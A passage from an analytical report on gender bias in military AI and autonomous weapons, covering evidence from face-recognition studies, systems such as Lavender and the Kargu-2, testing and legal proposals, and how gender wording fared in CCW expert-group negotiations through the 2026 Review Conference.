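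Scholars studied these assumptions well before the debate about AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite Sarah Shoker's *Military-age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain location are lawful targets. Such research shows where a gendered rule could come from, but not whether software has learned it. The one American project that Nasu mentions, the National Security Agency's SKYNET, experimented with machine learning to find targets from behaviour such as mobile phone use. Nasu reports that it did not yield the desired results, which is a separate problem from gender bias.

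### Faces, voices and photographs

Civilian software is the easiest to test but the furthest from the battlefield. The most famous test, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), examined three commercial programs that guess from a photograph of a face whether a person is a man or a woman. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), each program was wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate exceeded 20 per cent in one program and 34 per cent in the other two. The study separated its results by both sex and skin type because an average across all the photographs would have hidden this gap.

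These figures are eight years old and describe products on sale at the time, so they don't measure the error rates of current software. They are still good evidence that companies can sell a system that works well for one group and badly for another. Human Rights Watch adds that facial recognition is typically less effective for women, and agrees with Chandler that voice recognition is too. It also cites a study that found facial analysis software is more likely to misclassify transgender and non-binary people.

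Other civilian examples show errors that depend on culture as well as sex. Chandler describes programs that labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. The programs were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures from the internet. More than half of the pictures came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3 per cent from China and India. Chandler also quotes a speaker from the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said that data sets for current AI did not represent the world's terrain or its faces.

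The results of *Gender Shades* may not apply directly to weapons, because the programs it tested did a different task. They received a clear picture of a face and classified the person's gender, whereas a weapon must first detect a person in a scene and then, if it distinguishes between people at all, classify that person as a fighter or not. A program that misclassifies a woman as a man may still detect her without difficulty. In images from a drone, a face may also be hidden or only a few pixels wide, so software has to rely on body shape, movement, clothing and whatever the person is carrying.

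Thermal cameras differ even more from ordinary photography, because they record the heat a body gives off instead of the light it reflects. Skin tone, which mattered so much in *Gender Shades*, should therefore matter much less. But loose clothing can hide the outline of a warm body, so software might detect women less reliably where they wear long, loose garments and men do not. A person also stands out less against hot ground, so the software might equally have more trouble with men who work outside in the heat of the day. The size of a gap in face analysis does not predict whether either would happen. Finding out would require a test on aerial or thermal footage labelled with each person's sex.

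The civilian results would apply more directly to some weapon designs. A drone that searched for a named person by face, as STM's claims suggest the Kargu-2 might, would depend on the kind of software that Human Rights Watch reports works less well for women. If a military automated the check that B. described, a program that mistook a woman for a man would remove her only safeguard. In such designs, the civilian studies would be evidence about a component of the weapon, but the military would still have to test that component with its own cameras and microphones.

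More data may not fix such faults. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of a model that an autonomous weapon could use. In the test, the model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Additional data only increased the model's confidence. The test concerned disability, but a model could become just as confident in a false rule about men if most of its new examples followed that rule.

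### Is bias in military systems unproven?

None of this evidence measures gender bias in an autonomous weapon, as researchers who worry about the problem concede. Chandler wrote in 2021 that evidence of bias in civilian AI was easy to find but that there was less research on military uses. At the end of 2024, Blanchard and Bruun still called the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI "relatively underexplored". These researchers infer that the problem extends to military AI because militaries use similar machine learning methods and their records come from wars in which people already made assumptions about men.

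The inference is strong enough to justify testing, but nobody can derive a future weapon's false-positive rate from the error rate of a 2018 face program. The lack of military figures is also weak evidence against such errors, because the armed forces that could produce the figures control the systems, the footage and usually the investigation of who died. Nasu places the burden of proof on those who raise ethical objections to autonomous weapons. For targeting errors, the law supports the opposite view, because commanders and operators have a duty to verify targets, as Nasu acknowledges. A military that does not know how often its software mistakes civilian men for fighters will find it hard to show that it has met this duty.

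Nasu also suggests that a commander can guard against bias by confining a weapon such as the Kargu-2 to an area where no civilians are expected and taking every feasible precaution to keep them out. If the area is empty of civilians, the weapon cannot mistake any of them for fighters. But this protection depends entirely on the commander's judgement that no civilians are there, and a commander who presumes that any man still in the area must be a fighter reintroduces the bias before the weapon is launched. Nasu accepts that the software might still fail to recognise fighters who were wounded or trying to surrender.

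### Could machines err less than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons should be compared with people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out their reasoning in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. They argue that a robot need not be perfect, because the human conduct it would replace "is not always a very high standard". Heyns added that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. Ronald Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them comply with the law.

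The officer B. similarly told +972 Magazine that Lavender's statistics deserved far more trust than the judgement of a newly bereaved soldier. The American counting rule also supports this side, since the people who reportedly applied it presumed that dead men were militants without using an algorithm. Human Rights Watch replies that human operators may learn to check their biases and may be held accountable for them. That is true of some operators, but developers can also correct every copy of a program at once, although they would first have to measure its bias.

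But a machine can make fewer errors overall than soldiers do and still have a wider gender gap. If soldiers wrongly marked 60 of 1,000 civilian men and 40 of 1,000 civilian women as fighters, a machine that wrongly marked 50 of the men and 5 of the women would be safer for both groups, even though a civilian man's risk would rise from one and a half times a woman's to ten times. A machine that wrongly marked 80 men and 5 women would also make fewer errors than the soldiers, 85 instead of 100, but it would put civilian men at greater risk than the soldiers did. If a developer published only the total number of errors, both machines would look like improvements.

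The number of targets matters too. According to +972 Magazine, in earlier wars Israeli officers investigated each human target individually, and the list held only a few dozen senior militants. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean five people wrongly marked on a list of 50, and 3,700 on a list of 37,000. Even if human investigators had been wrong 40 per cent of the time, they would have wrongly marked only 20 people on the short list. The officers said the army used Lavender for its speed, and +972 Magazine reports no comparison of its accuracy with that of the slower human process it replaced.

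## What should be done, and what have governments agreed?

In its 2021 report, UNIDIR asks militaries to document and test their AI for gender bias. SIPRI argues that existing law already obliges them to deal with bias, while WILPF and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that stops machines from targeting people at all. A government could adopt all three proposals, but they rest on different judgements about how much improving the software can protect civilians. At the GGE, governments have struggled to agree even to mention gender.

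### Testing by gender, age and race

In that report, Chandler borrows two tools from civilian AI research. A datasheet, from a team led by Timnit Gebru, records a data set's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. A model card, from a related team led by Margaret Mitchell, reports how well a finished model works for different groups of people. Mitchell's team tried the card on a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and the team suggested further training on pictures of older men.

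That measure alone would be misleading for a weapon. In the earlier example, it would make civilian women seem at greater risk than civilian men, even though the system wrongly marked far more of the men.

Chandler also wants tests for combinations of gender, age and race, since a system may work well for women on average but badly for older women from one ethnic group. These tests need a lot of data. If a test set of 1,000 civilians covers two genders, four age bands and five ethnic groups, each of the 40 combinations has 25 people on average. A system that wrongly marks 8 per cent of one such group would still have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes on 25 people, in which case the test would miss the problem.

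Independent testers would run these checks, using scenarios that differ from the training data. Chandler wants the reviewers to include experts on gender, and suggests that an international committee should evaluate some of the software that identifies people, but militaries have obvious reasons not to show foreigners how they find their targets. UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet makes a more modest suggestion to add gender reviews to the national legal reviews in which states check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Lawyers with access to secret material could then carry out the reviews, but each state would be judging its own weapons.

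Chandler doubts that voluntary principles will achieve much. She cites a study which found that AI ethics guidelines in Ireland and the United Kingdom reassured investors and the public and helped to deflect regulation. She therefore wants governments to hold those responsible for gendered harm to account, and to suspend or ban military AI that has "the potential to continue or exacerbate gender-based harms". Almost any weapon could meet that standard if misused, so a workable rule would have to specify how much evidence of harm is enough and who decides.

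### What existing law already requires

SIPRI's August 2025 report on bias in military AI bases duties to address bias on existing IHL, above all the rule on precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so they need to know when the software is likely to be wrong. If tests show that it often mistakes civilian men for fighters, the attacker must check the men's status another way, choose another weapon or not attack. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker has to do this before launch.

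Bode (2024) points out in *Falling under the radar* that bias also makes a weapon harder to predict. Users often cannot tell which features of the data led to an output, and the data for a military system may come from one type of operation in one conflict. A commander who uses the system in a different war may not know its error rate there, and so may have no sound basis for deciding which precautions are enough.

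The United States took a narrower view of error in a paper for the GGE's first formal meeting in 2017, arguing that prohibitions should address "intentional wrongdoing" and that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war. This is partly compatible with SIPRI's position. A military that never tested its software on civilian men has skipped a check it could have made, which is closer to the negligence that speakers at DCAF's March 2026 roundtable warned about than to an accident such as a sensor failing without warning.

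The legal route has the great advantage of needing no negotiation, because the duties already apply. They also cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not. But IHL sets no acceptable false-positive rate, and the word "feasible" is open to argument. A military could say that it had too little data to test a system separately on civilian men and women, and outsiders without access to the data would struggle to contradict it.

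### Would better data make a weapon fairer?

Stop Killer Robots has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and on systems that use sensors to target human beings. The ICRC took a similar position in 2021 and repeated it before the GGE's last session. An ICRC working paper (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a house where fighters sleep becomes a military objective only through its use, so the ICRC's rule would prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking it.

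Under a ban on machines that select people as targets, no software would have to decide which men are fighters. Supporters prefer a ban to correcting the software, partly because they doubt that anyone can correct it. WILPF's disarmament director, Acheson (2025), responded to SIPRI's report in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, arguing that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. Bode makes the related point that some civilian systems worked acceptably in tests before researchers found them to be biased.

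Another objection applies even if the corrections work. To recognise women or members of a minority more reliably, a developer needs more pictures and recordings of them, and the result may be a weapon that is better at finding and killing them. Chandler concedes that the people whom a targeting system must represent adequately "are also targets who can be killed". She adds that for many people, inclusion in such systems will ultimately mean technology designed to surveil, criminalise and control them.

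Whether the objection holds depends on which error the new data corrects. Suppose a weapon detects 700 of 1,000 civilian women and wrongly marks 1 per cent of those, or seven women, as fighters. With more pictures of women in its training data, it detects 950 and, at the same error rate, wrongly marks nine or ten. Better detection puts slightly more women at risk of direct attack, but it also gives the attacker a much more accurate count of the women near a target, which protects them if the attacker uses the count to call off excessive strikes.

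Improving the data on civilian men is easier to defend. If investigators establish who fought and developers correct the labels, the software will misclassify fewer civilian men as fighters, without making any of them easier to kill. But an army might respond to greater accuracy by using the weapon more. If the false-positive rate fell from 8 to 2 per cent while the number of civilians assessed rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the number wrongly marked would rise from 80 to 100.

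Equal error rates are also a poor goal on their own. A developer could close the gap between an error rate of 8 per cent for men and 1 per cent for women by raising the women's rate to 8 per cent, which would help nobody. A useful standard would cap the error rate for every group and limit the gap between groups, though no accuracy standard protects people whom a government wants to kill.

Bode concludes that technical solutions cannot be enough, because the technology reflects the society that makes it. She wants to change both the data and the professional culture of engineering and computing. UNIDIR's factsheet reports that 92 per cent of software professionals are men, and that women make up only a third of the diplomats at arms control meetings such as the GGE's. If more women held these jobs, they might notice failures that men overlook, particularly failures to recognise women. It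 is less clear that they would catch the assumption about civilian men, because women who work as analysts or officers can share it.

Chandler supports limits on autonomous weapons, but replies to the campaigners that a ban "will not be sufficient" because militaries use AI in many other ways. Her examples include recruitment software that passes over qualified women and relief programmes that omit what women and girls need. In the more serious case of Lavender, officers authorised each bombing, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have restricted the system or the check that the target was male.

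A ban would not remove bias from every autonomous attack either. Even if a weapon may attack only tanks, someone must still estimate how many civilians are nearby, and old records that count dead men as fighters would distort that estimate. A ban would also be hard to enforce. After the attacks in Libya, outsiders could not establish whether an operator had controlled the Kargu-2, and inspectors would face the same difficulty with any drone that can attack with or without an operator's control. But unlike testing, a ban doesn't depend on the military that uses a weapon to measure and report its own errors.

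### How gender stayed out of the drafts

Gender first came up at the GGE in 2017 and 2018, when the discussion was mainly about including gender perspectives and more women in delegations. From 2019, the group also discussed gender and racial bias in data sets and algorithms, according to UNIDIR's factsheet. In the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta's account, a draft of the 2019 report noted that the weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination, and no state contested the paragraph during the discussion. It was missing from the version that delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored.

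In 2021, ten states (the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Palestine and seven Latin American countries, including Costa Rica and Panama) argued in a joint paper that weapon systems are not neutral, because the data behind them can carry gender and racial bias. This argument was part of their case for a ban. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they wanted a new protocol, a treaty added to the CCW, that would prohibit autonomous weapons directed at people.

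The dispute was sharpest that September, over a draft that listed "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a consideration. Chandler's Global Observatory article *AI is Often Biased* (2021) reports that several states and civil society groups welcomed the phrase, while others, whom it does not name, objected that researchers first had to establish whether AI systems were biased.

Chandler answered the objectors with a review of 133 biased AI systems from different economic sectors, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. UNIDIR's factsheet later cited the review as covering 133 AI systems. Leaving out the word "biased" makes it look as if the review found gender bias in 44 per cent of all AI systems. The review wasn't about weapons, and the objectors were right that military evidence was scarce. But the draft only named bias as something to consider,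 and states can consider a risk before anyone has measured it.

In 2022 eight states, most of them from the group of ten, went further and drafted a complete treaty. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists the draft among that year's submissions as "Protocol VI". It would have required states to ensure that weapons do not rely on data sets that "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". Read literally, this clause would rule out almost any record of a past war. It would also not cover a hand-written rule to attack every adult man in a zone, because such a rule needs no data set.

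The argument continued on 17 May 2023, when the chair's draft report referred only to automation bias and "unintended bias". The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, and Canada proposed listing ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica and Panama supported them. Mexico wanted measures to prevent bias, not just to mitigate it. The final report still encouraged states only to reduce automation bias in operators and "unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities". A single objection can be enough to remove a phrase from a consensus document, and the document does not record who objected.

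In September 2023, Caribbean states adopted a declaration that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination on grounds including race, religion, gender and age. But few of those states belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the declaration could not bind the armed forces most likely to build the weapons.

In March 2024, the GGE held its most substantive discussion of bias until then, centred on a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six sponsors (Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama), as does Bode. UNIDIR's *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a notice for an event that August, mentions ten states without naming them. The difference may be due to states that joined after the paper first appeared, but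 only the six are on record as sponsors.

The list includes states from both sides of the usual divide. Costa Rica and Panama had been among the ten states that wanted to ban weapons directed at people. Canada, at the same session, also sponsored draft articles with the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and others that based prohibitions and other measures on existing IHL. A government can evidently worry about bias without supporting the campaigners' treaty. Agreement on remedies was harder to find. UNIDIR's notice described concrete suggestions as "still under-studied and under-discussed", and the InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which Stop Killer Robots funded, identified deadlocks over how to put the group's ideas about bias into practice.

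The chair's rolling text, a series of drafts for a possible instrument, kept to the general wording. The September 2024 draft referred to unwanted bias in data sets and unwanted automation bias. In *The issue of bias*, a paper for the youth organisation Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2024) objected that these two types did not cover the full range of bias. The disarmament organisation Article 36 (2025) said the November 2024 draft did not engage strongly with weapons aimed at people, including the danger that biases in their design would lead to discrimination.

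The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS still referred to "unintended bias", including bias in data sets, and never mentioned gender. General wording covers disability, ethnicity and any other trait that a list might leave out, and more governments can accept it. But a developer could satisfy it by addressing bias only in the neutral, technical sense, for example by showing that the training pictures match the local terrain and weather. Without an explicit reference to gender, a military would not have to compare its errors for civilian men and civilian women.

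### The 2026 report and the Review Conference

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The 128 states that belong to the CCW had agreed on basic elements for defining the weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The group's mandate was to draft these elements "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument, so nothing in the report, including anything on bias, is binding in itself. The ICRC's proposals for that session included adding a prohibition on targeting people, which the draft report still lacked.

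Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye disagreed. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that the report's references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Türkiye was objecting to any binding text, which is not evidence that it opposed naming gender.

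The number of states declaring the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 23 October 2026, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's Review Conference, proposed a mandate to complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October.

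The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This majority could not carry the decision because the conference required consensus, and Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the conference decided on its last day that the expert group would continue drafting until 2028. It left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.
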